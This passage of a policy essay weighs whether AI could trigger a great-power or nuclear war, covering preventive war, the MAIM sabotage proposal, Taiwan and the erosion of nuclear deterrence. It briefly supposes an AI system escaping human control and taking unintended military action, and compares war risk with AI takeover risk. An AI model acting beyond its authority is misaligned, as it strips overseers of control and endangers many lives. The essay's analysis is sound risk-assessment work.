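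The routes also aren't independent. Hostility between the United States and China would make most of them more dangerous at once, while secure second-strike forces and good crisis communication would block several. If the six routes in the example always succeeded or failed together, the total would be 0.1 percent, not 0.6. Kempkey and colleagues warn that they may be counting the spread of AI capabilities more than once because it drives several of their routes. They also warn that they may be underestimating the total because routes can reinforce each other. For example, a false alarm is more dangerous if leaders already fear that their submarines are vulnerable.

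Some routes to war share an assumption with takeover, that AI will become powerful enough to confer a decisive strategic advantage. A government has much less reason to start a preventive war over AGI if it doesn't expect its rival to gain such an advantage. Someone who doubts that AI will ever become that powerful should therefore lower their estimates of the risk of both takeover and preventive war, though governments might still fight over a mistaken belief. Better surveillance, autonomous weapons and disinformation could cause a war without any such advantage.

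The existing weapons and rivalries make war easy to imagine, but they don't show how much AI adds to the risk. The great powers have had nuclear weapons for decades without fighting a nuclear war. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that a war of any origin directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 percent. Even if AI were responsible for the entire 2 percent, and takeover had the 10 percent chance that Ord gave it, war would account for only a sixth of the combined risk. For war to account for half, either takeover would have to be much less likely than Ord thought, or most of the risk from war would have to come from other catastrophes it causes.

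## The view that AI is unlikely to cause a great-power war

Some security analysts accept that AI could cause a war in several ways but doubt that it will. RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak made this case in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). According to RAND's summary of the article, they think none of the six ways is likely to trigger a major war directly, because the forces that restrained states in the past still do. Leaders usually try to contain a crisis, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis-management procedures limit the risk further.

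### Six routes to war

A state that gained a large military or economic advantage from AI might see new opportunities for aggression. Deterrence is the main restraint, because a stronger conventional army can't protect a country's cities from nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI would remove this threat. He discusses the question in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania.

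Even with AGI, attacking an equal would also be a gamble. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived their enemies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and moved forces toward the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might identify the best gamble, but it couldn't guarantee the outcome.

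The state that is falling behind might start a preventive war. Deterrence should discourage this too, since a government would be risking destruction now to avoid weakness later. But deterrence works only on leaders who expect it to keep working. Much like Geist and Lohn, Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a government might attack because it misjudges what its rival's AI could do.

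AI could also reduce the losses an aggressor expects, for example by replacing soldiers with machines. But a leader who attacks a nuclear power would still risk losing cities, which is a greater loss than soldiers. Leaders have less reason for restraint when the target is a small country without nuclear weapons, and great powers can be drawn into such wars.

If AI caused economic and social upheaval, leaders might turn to foreign aggression to deflect anger at home. But a government that only wants a distraction has little reason to pick an enemy that could destroy it.

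A war could also start by accident, if an AI system malfunctioned or people lost control of it and it took military action that no one intended. Human oversight and the armed forces' own interests reduce this risk. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that militaries want their weapons to work and test them strictly. Doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI in critical systems have been a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. In 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was an error. If a military came to trust an AI warning system completely, it might remove officers like Petrov, or the officers might stop questioning its warnings.

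The last route is bad advice from AI tools, which might give leaders false information or push them toward force. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

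Biddle's title may overstate the danger, since both governments would have had many chances to de-escalate after a boarding. Human oversight worked in the end, but people had also written the report, passed it on and planned an operation around it. The risk of war depends on how often AI produces errors like this and what share of them people catch, and one case can't establish either number.

### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

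Peter W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about military technology, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear strike. An enemy could manipulate the data such a system relied on, and there are no training data on how to fight a nuclear war. A US law calls for keeping a person involved in nuclear decisions, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

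Singer grants that technology may improve and laws may change, so his main argument is political. Ordering a nuclear strike would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and Singer thinks people confident enough to reach high office won't leave it to a machine or follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. He expects authoritarian rulers to be even less willing to do so.

Singer also sees little military demand for AI in nuclear decisions. Armies want AI for conventional war, in which they must find and hit large numbers of moving targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war with Iran. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

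Leo Keay takes a similar position in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. Keay thinks human judgment must remain central and AI will matter mostly as a tool for studying how wars escalate. In his own simulations, nuclear weapons tended to appear when one side was about to lose a regional conventional war, well before its survival was at stake. If real leaders behaved the same way, a conventional war between great powers would be more dangerous than the logic of mutual destruction suggests.

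Soviet history complicates the claim that authoritarian rulers won't delegate. By most accounts, the Cold War system Perimeter was designed to look for signs of a nuclear attack and contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. People would still have carried out the launch, and experts disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Leaders might also choose to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which would give a government that wanted to look resolute a reason to hand over some control.

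Even if Singer is right about delegation, his essay is poor support for the view that AI adds little to the risk of war. He thinks AI is making it more likely that *people* will start a nuclear war, and a war that people start because of AI is still AI-triggered. He gives three reasons:

- **The arms race.** China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Singer doubts that leaders would accept being so far behind in AI, because they fear that a rival's lead could become permanent.
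- **Miscalculation.** Besides the difficulty of measuring a rival's AI, Singer points to AI-generated fakes, which have already misled heads of state.
- **Speed.** Hypersonic weapons that use AI to maneuver around defenses could cut the time for deciding on a response from 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10.

Slovic and Lin (2026) make a related argument about current systems in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They warn that AI could worsen people's mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, even if humans still make the decision.

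### How AI could make war less likely

AI might also prevent wars. Horowitz notes that a system that recognized missile launches faster would give leaders more time to think before responding. Algorithms might also avoid some of the mistakes that tired, angry or badly trained people make in war. Keay adds that nuclear strategy rests on a few real crises and limited war games. Planners could use AI to explore far more ways a crisis might unfold and find weaknesses in their assumptions before a real crisis exposed them.

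The political scientist Sarah Kreps is more optimistic about AGI. In her paper for the RAND and Perry World House collection, she argues that most crises escalate because adversaries misread each other, and that AGI could help by forecasting, for example, how a rival would interpret a blockade or what damage sanctions would do. Governments and companies could build and control their own simulations while agreeing on common tests and formats. If rivals then expected roughly the same consequences from a given move, they would have a better basis for diplomacy. Kreps acknowledges that leaders could rely too heavily on shared forecasts that were wrong.

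Better verification could make agreements easier to reach. Kreps suggests that tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use would let states monitor each other's AI development without intrusive inspections. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* raises the possibility of an AI system that both sides trust to judge whether they are keeping an agreement. They would first need to be sure that neither side had tampered with it.

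Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Kreps, explain that limits on AI are hard to verify because military and civilian AI systems are often functionally identical. Inspectors would therefore have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that would make military systems recognizable, such as distinct hardware or watermarks.

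### The uncertain years before AGI

Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Kreps compares the present with the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

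She therefore argues that developing AGI quickly could be safer than developing it slowly, as long as governments can observe enough of each other's progress. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues the opposite in the same collection. He expects fast competition to make companies and states cut corners on safety and security, and to make international crises more likely.

Their disagreement is partly about whether a race would shorten the dangerous period enough to offset the higher annual risk. To use invented numbers, a 20-year period with a 1 percent chance of war each year would carry a total risk of about 18 percent. A race that cut the period to 5 years would lower that total only if the annual chance stayed below about 4 percent.

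Kreps also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, the uncertain period is well under way and a race can't shorten it by much. The transparency that Kreps relies on isn't assured either. She concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival hides its own.

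Horowitz and Singer also have reasons to worry most about the early years. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people trust a new technology too much at first and too little later. Singer thinks the start of an arms race is the most dangerous stage, because leaders don't yet understand the new weapons. Before World War I, many believed that railroads and fast-firing artillery gave the attacker a decisive advantage. This belief encouraged a rush to war, but the technologies turned out to favor the defender. The risk in the next few years could therefore be well above the long-run average, even if AI eventually made war less likely.

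### How small a risk "unlikely" implies

There is little evidence to test any of these arguments. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, notes that claims about AI destabilizing deterrence rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative war games. Horowitz says it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about the effect of AI on nuclear stability. This lack of evidence is an equally good reason to distrust confident warnings and confident reassurance.

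The restraints that Burdette and colleagues describe also developed in a world without AGI. Horowitz analyzes only AI built for specific tasks, not AGI. Political leaders who would refuse to defer to today's unreliable systems might defer to one that has given better advice than their staff for years.

The restraints could also fail together. Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If AI undermined that confidence, it could both weaken deterrence and lead governments to relax human oversight.

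Even if the restraints hold well enough to make war unlikely, the remaining risk may be a substantial part of the total. "Unlikely" could mean one chance in a thousand or several in a hundred. Suppose again that an AI-triggered war would kill 800 million people on average and a takeover would kill all 8 billion. War's share of expected deaths from the two would then be:

| Chance of war added by AI | If the chance of takeover is 1% | If the chance of takeover is 10% |
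|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 percentage point | 9% | 1% |
| 3 percentage points | 23% | 3% |

Even if Burdette and colleagues are right that AI probably won't cause a major war, war could still account for almost a quarter of the expected deaths, but only if the chance of takeover is also fairly low. In the same case, war's share of the existential risk would be only about 3 percent, assuming as before that one such war in a hundred permanently ends humanity's prospects.

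## Whether an AI race would lead to preventive war

Preventive war is the danger that follows most directly from a race for AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But attacking a nuclear power could be suicidal, and two governments that both want to avoid war should be able to make a deal instead. That deal would depend, however, on the stronger state keeping its side once nobody could force it to.

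### The commitment problem

Fearon gave the classic account of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. But even if a rising state sincerely promises to be generous, it can demand more once it is stronger, and no higher authority will hold it to its word. The declining state knows this and may decide to fight now. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, credit the political scientist Robert Powell with the standard demonstration that a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides have complete information.

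An invented example shows how. Two states compete for a prize worth 1 now and 2 later. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 20 percent chance later. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize from then on, and fighting costs the declining state 0.1. If it attacks now, it can expect:

3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4

If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole prize, worth 1. Later, the rising state will give it no more than it could expect from fighting at that point. Peace is therefore worth at most:

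1 + (2 × 0.2 − 0.1) = 1.3

So the declining state attacks, even if its rival offers it the whole prize today. If the rising state also loses 0.1 by fighting, each state can expect 1.4 from the war, less than the 1.5 each would get from an even split of the prize now and later. They can't have that split because nobody can enforce the later part of it.

### When an attack is most likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines whether AGI would tempt states into preventive war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, names four variables that bear on this question. Clark (2025) lists them in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival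 is inevitable. After the first row, each row of the table changes one of these variables in the invented example.

| Change to the example | War now | Peace, at best | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Smaller shift: a 40 percent chance of winning later | 1.4 | 1.7 | No |
| Less effective attack: a 40 percent chance of winning now | 1.1 | 1.3 | No |
| Costlier war: fighting costs 1, as a nuclear war might | 0.5 | 1 | No |
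| Conflict less certain: a 50 percent chance that the rising state later shares the prize equally | 1.4 | 1.65 | No |

When war costs 1, the declining state won't fight later either, so it gives up the later prize entirely, but it is still better off at peace. If the cost rose only from 0.1 to 0.3, the state would still attack, because a later war would also cost 0.3. Peace becomes the better choice only when the cost exceeds 0.5. Fear of nuclear retaliation can therefore prevent an attack that a somewhat higher cost of war would not.

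According to the RAND paper, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, argues that if AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up, which reduces the pressure to attack.

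Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The second finding is a little surprising, since most discussions of preventive war are about a laggard attacking the leader.

The example suggests one reason for this. Suppose a state with a monopoly on AGI has an 80 percent chance of winning a war now and a 50 percent chance after its rival gets AGI too. Its chances fall by 30 percentage points, as the declining state's did before, but war is now worth 2.3 and peace at most 1.9. Even if war costs 1, attacking is worth 1.4 and peace only 1. A state at the height of its power has more to gain from war than one that is still only its rival's equal. However, a nuclear war could cost far more than 1, and an 80 percent chance of victory over a nuclear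 power assumes that AGI can do a great deal to protect its owner from retaliation.

Rendall and colleagues also give practical reasons to doubt that an AI race would lead to preventive war. An attacker might not be able to eliminate a rival's AI program, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may also dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace.

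Skepticism among leaders reduces the risk of preventive war, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it could also lead states to underestimate the risk of takeover. Clark sees the same dilemma in telling officials how powerful AI may become. Telling them seems clearly better than leaving them uninformed, but the officials who believe it are the most likely to consider an attack.

### What leaders believe

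A government might attack because it has misjudged its rival's AI. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, therefore advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. He concedes that the US government has little control over this, because companies seeking investment have good reason to make large claims. The government hasn't tried very hard to avoid overselling AI either; Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

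A mistaken belief is more dangerous if there is no time to correct it. Brundage argues that the usual reasons for thinking preventive war unlikely come from the Cold War, when the superpowers had years to work out theories of deterrence, hold talks between their armed forces and agree on confidence-building measures. AI could change the balance of power in weeks or months.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a fictional crisis. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support. Participants who thought AGI would give the first state to build it a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would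 have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might destabilize relations with China.

Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. If real officials behaved the same way, a convincing warning about misaligned AI might reduce the risk of war as well as the risk of AI takeover.

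Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in another exercise, a board game about the AI race, players whose governments seemed to be falling behind sometimes went further and used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Neither exercise shows how often a real government would do this, because players don't risk their own cities and a scenario about a race to AGI encourages them to take AGI seriously. The exercises are better evidence that beliefs about a first-mover advantage affect what people recommend.

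The current beliefs of leaders in Washington and Beijing are more reassuring. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay, Mazarr finds that American officials expect to stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't expect to be at a profound disadvantage soon. The Chinese tend to view the competition as gradual and to care about using AI widely as well as building the best model. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then to steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Attacking the United States to stop it from reaching AGI would defeat that plan.

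Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points to evidence that leads in AI don't last. Users of Cursor, a popular programming tool, switched to a new favorite model almost every month in 2025, and four of the six most-used models on one international service in April 2026 were Chinese. But these rankings partly reflect price, and a model that is popular with programmers may have little military use. A small lead might also grow if AI began to automate AI research. Whether political leaders stay calm may depend on whether that automation is gradual enough for the laggard to keep up.

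### Deterrence by sabotage

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states' fear of each other's AI projects might keep them from racing. They argued that no superpower would wait while a rival built a superintelligence. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, either covertly, by spoiling the training of its models, or openly, by attacking its data centers.

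Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In principle, no state has to attack, because each knows that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, so none makes one. The commitment problem leaves the declining state to choose between fighting and trusting its rival, but MAIM adds the option of stopping the shift in power before it happens.

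RAND researchers quickly objected, first in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In his later essay, Mazarr argues that the threat isn't believable because the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. He adds that there is no obvious time to attack, since nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable. Each government would also have to watch the other's research with something close to paranoia, and a misunderstanding could start a war.

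Mazarr also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards. He argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Delaney responds to some of these objections in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He grants that there are no clear red lines but notes that vague threats can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its drones, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. China could also start with cyberattacks and escalate slowly, which would show how serious it was and leave time to negotiate. Delaney thinks sabotage could work, at least for a while, because so much computing power is concentrated in a few places.

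Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three steps and gives each a rough probability:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- If it did expect this, there is a 60 percent chance that it would set American AI back by at least six months, by means that could range from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes.
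- If it did that, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI development. They also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney doesn't calculate this figure, but it matters more for the risk of war.

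Many of these confrontations would end short of war. Delaney considers cyberattacks and anonymous sabotage much more likely than missile strikes, and the United States might respond by moving its work to fortified underground data centers. But if even a tenth of them became great-power wars, the chance of such a war would be 1.7 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgment and apply only if the United States is trying to build superintelligence alone, so they aren't a forecast for the century.

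People who most fear an AI takeover may think the risk of war worth running, just as Yudkowsky and Soares would risk nuclear war to stop an unregistered data center. Delaney notes that the disagreement over MAIM even affects where to put data centers. Supporters would build them in remote places so a rival could destroy them without killing many people, while opponents would fortify them.

### A race that defeats itself

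*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) offers a different reason not to race. Americans who want their country to build superintelligence first usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence and have good reason to attack it before it succeeded.

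The United States could escape this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence meant, but that contradicts the assumption that governments understand it. It might keep the project secret, but superintelligence would probably require too much infrastructure to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, in which case the United States could easily lose.

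Katzke and Futerman don't expect an all-out nuclear attack, because American retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. They think a government might instead try a limited strike on data centers or chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps small nuclear weapons. The possibility of keeping the conflict limited could make an attack more tempting. Mueller similarly argues that all-out wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is so obvious, but that smaller attacks may look safe and can escalate into a major war.

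The argument depends on assumptions that Katzke and Futerman explicitly say they are not defending. It does establish that if either the case for racing or the case for fearing preventive war fails, the other fails too.

The risks of war and takeover both depend to some extent on how fast AI improves. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could keep pace. Its developers are also most likely to lose control of it if its abilities grow that fast. Evidence that AI progress will be gradual should therefore lower both risks, and may leave war's share of the total about the same.

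Whether rivals could agree not to race depends partly on what a state would gain by racing alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and that a state that holds back while the other races gets 0. If racing alone yields 4, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and states are likely to break promises to hold back. But if racing alone yields only 2, because it might provoke a war or end in loss of control, each state prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and mutual inspections could solve it.

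RAND's models mostly start from the more pessimistic case. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one with fewer precautions, and assumes that exactly one of them gets AGI first. They speed up if they think the benefits of being first outweigh the added risks. If they think the risks are larger, they may still speed up, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

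*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) comes closer to the problem of preventive attack. In the simplest version of its model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", the option of a preemptive strike, or repeated play makes the situation less stable, even though repetition often makes cooperation easier. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous capabilities to others.

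These models can't estimate the probability of war, since their results follow from the payoffs their designers chose. But both support the pattern in RAND's exercise, that governments have less reason to fight each other when they think they have more to lose together.

### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, return to the commitment problem and ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them as independent states. They doubt that such an advantage is technically likely, but fear of it might still lead a rival to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

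They identify two obstacles. The first is the shift in power. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might not restrain a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an enemy, and other states might no longer be able to do so. The second is that a country's intentions can change. A sincere promise from one government doesn't bind the next, and even the same leaders may become more aggressive when dominance is within reach.

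Full reassurance may therefore be impossible if a rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage and wants to exploit it. Patell and Guest think a real rival would be much less sure. It might doubt that the advantage was possible, that the United States would achieve or abuse it, or that it would last. Promises then need only make an attack look worse than waiting. In the invented example, war is prevented if the declining state gets the whole prize today and there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the rising state would share the later prize equally.

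Some proposals would make promises harder to break by building them into the technology. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behavior. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers hardware that might let states assure each other that their AI projects won't upset the balance of power, or at least won't threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such tight constraints.

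A state can also make itself harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop defenses against rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to get through the transition to AGI without a disaster, whoever develops it first. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM combines similar measures with a formal promise not to attack a rival's AI, good intelligence about the rival's progress, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

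Resilience doesn't depend on trust, and it threatens rivals less than new weapons would. In the invented example, reducing the attacker's chance of success from 50 to 40 percent is enough to keep the peace. But spare data centers and heavy security are expensive, and Mueller expects private companies to resist them. Protection can also conflict with reassurance, because a state may seem less threatening when its rivals can still punish it or stop its AI program.

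### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for the AI race to turn into a war. China claims the island, and the AI industry depends on the chip factories there. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

China could carry out a preventive attack without bombing the United States by blockading Taiwan or striking its chip factories. Either would slow American AI development, and the damage to China might be smaller because US export controls already limit its access to the best chips. But China's economy also depends on Taiwanese chips, and an attack would risk war with the United States. The factories also give the United States more reason to defend Taiwan, so each side's stake in the island grows as AI becomes more valuable.

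A war over Taiwan might start for reasons unrelated to AI, but Mueller notes that either side might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Delaney adds that strikes on American data centers would seem less outlandish than they do now if the United States and China were already fighting. In that case, only the added destruction would count as AI-triggered, but it could be considerable.

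An exercise by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, suggested that an intense conventional war over Taiwan could lead to a limited nuclear war, but not automatically to an all-out one. The researchers tested this further by running simulations with a language model they had trained on the exercise's data, so the simulations add little independent support.

Diplomacy has improved somewhat. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. As long as that holds, Beijing has little reason to fight over the chips such a race would require. It might reconsider if American AI improved so quickly that China no longer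 expected to catch up.

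## Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

Fear of nuclear retaliation is the main reason to doubt that an AI race would end in preventive war. If AI let one state destroy its rival's nuclear weapons or shoot down its missiles, the stronger state could attack safely, and the weaker one would have reason to act before it lost its weapons.

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), a paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon explains why the ability to retaliate matters so much. Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a large economy and population brought safety. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities without defeating those forces first. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very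 dangerous to invade.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. As the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* points out, the United States is 15 times as wealthy as Russia but still can't force it to give up what it cares about most. Even explosive economic growth from AGI wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival unless AGI also protected the country from retaliation.

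### Why almost disarming a rival isn't enough

A ballistic missile submarine carries a dozen or more missiles, many with several warheads. A single submarine that survived an attack could destroy several of the attacker's cities, and so could a few land-based missiles. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes President Trump on how many nuclear weapons a country needs: "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth."

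Suppose a state has 50 mobile missile launchers, and an attacker has a 98 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36 percent. The table shows how this chance changes with the attacker's success rate per launcher and the number of launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
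|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

The strikes in a real attack might not be independent. If they all relied on the same tracking system and succeeded or failed together, the chance of complete success would be 98 percent. In the other 2 percent of cases, all 50 launchers would survive. An attack that one AI system planned and ran from start to finish might be closer to this case.

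*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a government would have to gain before a first strike was worth the risk:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

Here *π* is the chance of disarming the rival completely, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is the attacker's losses whether or not the strike succeeds. If *I* is small, a 36 percent chance of success justifies an attack only if the prize is worth at least about 1.7 times the damage from retaliation. With a 98 percent chance, the prize need only be worth about a fiftieth of the damage. A ruthless government might take that gamble for lasting dominance over its rivals. Deterrence can therefore work without certain retaliation, but not if the attacker is nearly certain of avoiding it.

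### Three ways to disarm a rival

AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by helping an attacker find and destroy a rival's weapons. It could combine data from huge numbers of sensors to track submarines, and it could help recognize mobile launchers. But the attacker would need to know where every submarine and launcher was at about the same time, and destroy them all before any crew could fire. It would also have to deal with bombers, some of which might be in the air, and with any weapons the rival had hidden.

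Another is missile defense. Stopping a whole arsenal would require an almost perfect defense, but after a first strike, the defense would only have to stop the missiles that survived. An imperfect first strike and an imperfect defense could therefore prevent retaliation together even if neither could alone. In the example of the 50 launchers, suppose that each carries one missile and that interceptors stop 90 percent of those fired. The chance that nothing gets through rises from 36 to 90 percent. However, the same interceptors would have only about a 19 percent chance of stopping all 16 missiles from a surviving submarine.

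The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could make interceptors cheap enough for a superpower to build in enormous numbers, though today's defenses are far too small. A rival would probably notice a project of that size and would have time to respond before it was finished.

The third way is a cyberattack on the systems that a rival's leaders use to command nuclear forces. Cutting communications would disarm the rival only temporarily. Fearon points out that the attacker would therefore also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored communications. Sabotaging the weapons might disable them for longer, but the rival could eventually repair or replace them.

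The attacker would also need to know that every backup had failed. If the rival had a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, designed to allow retaliation even after headquarters lost contact, cutting communications might help cause the launch the attacker wanted to prevent.

### Fearon's case for deterrence

Fearon doubts that AGI, or even superintelligence, could make any of this reliable, first because its information would be limited. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans of attack, an AGI can't predict the choice, because it can't observe the details that determine how the coin lands. A submarine captain could choose a course the same way. Complex events are also hard to predict because their outcomes depend on countless small interactions that nobody can observe.

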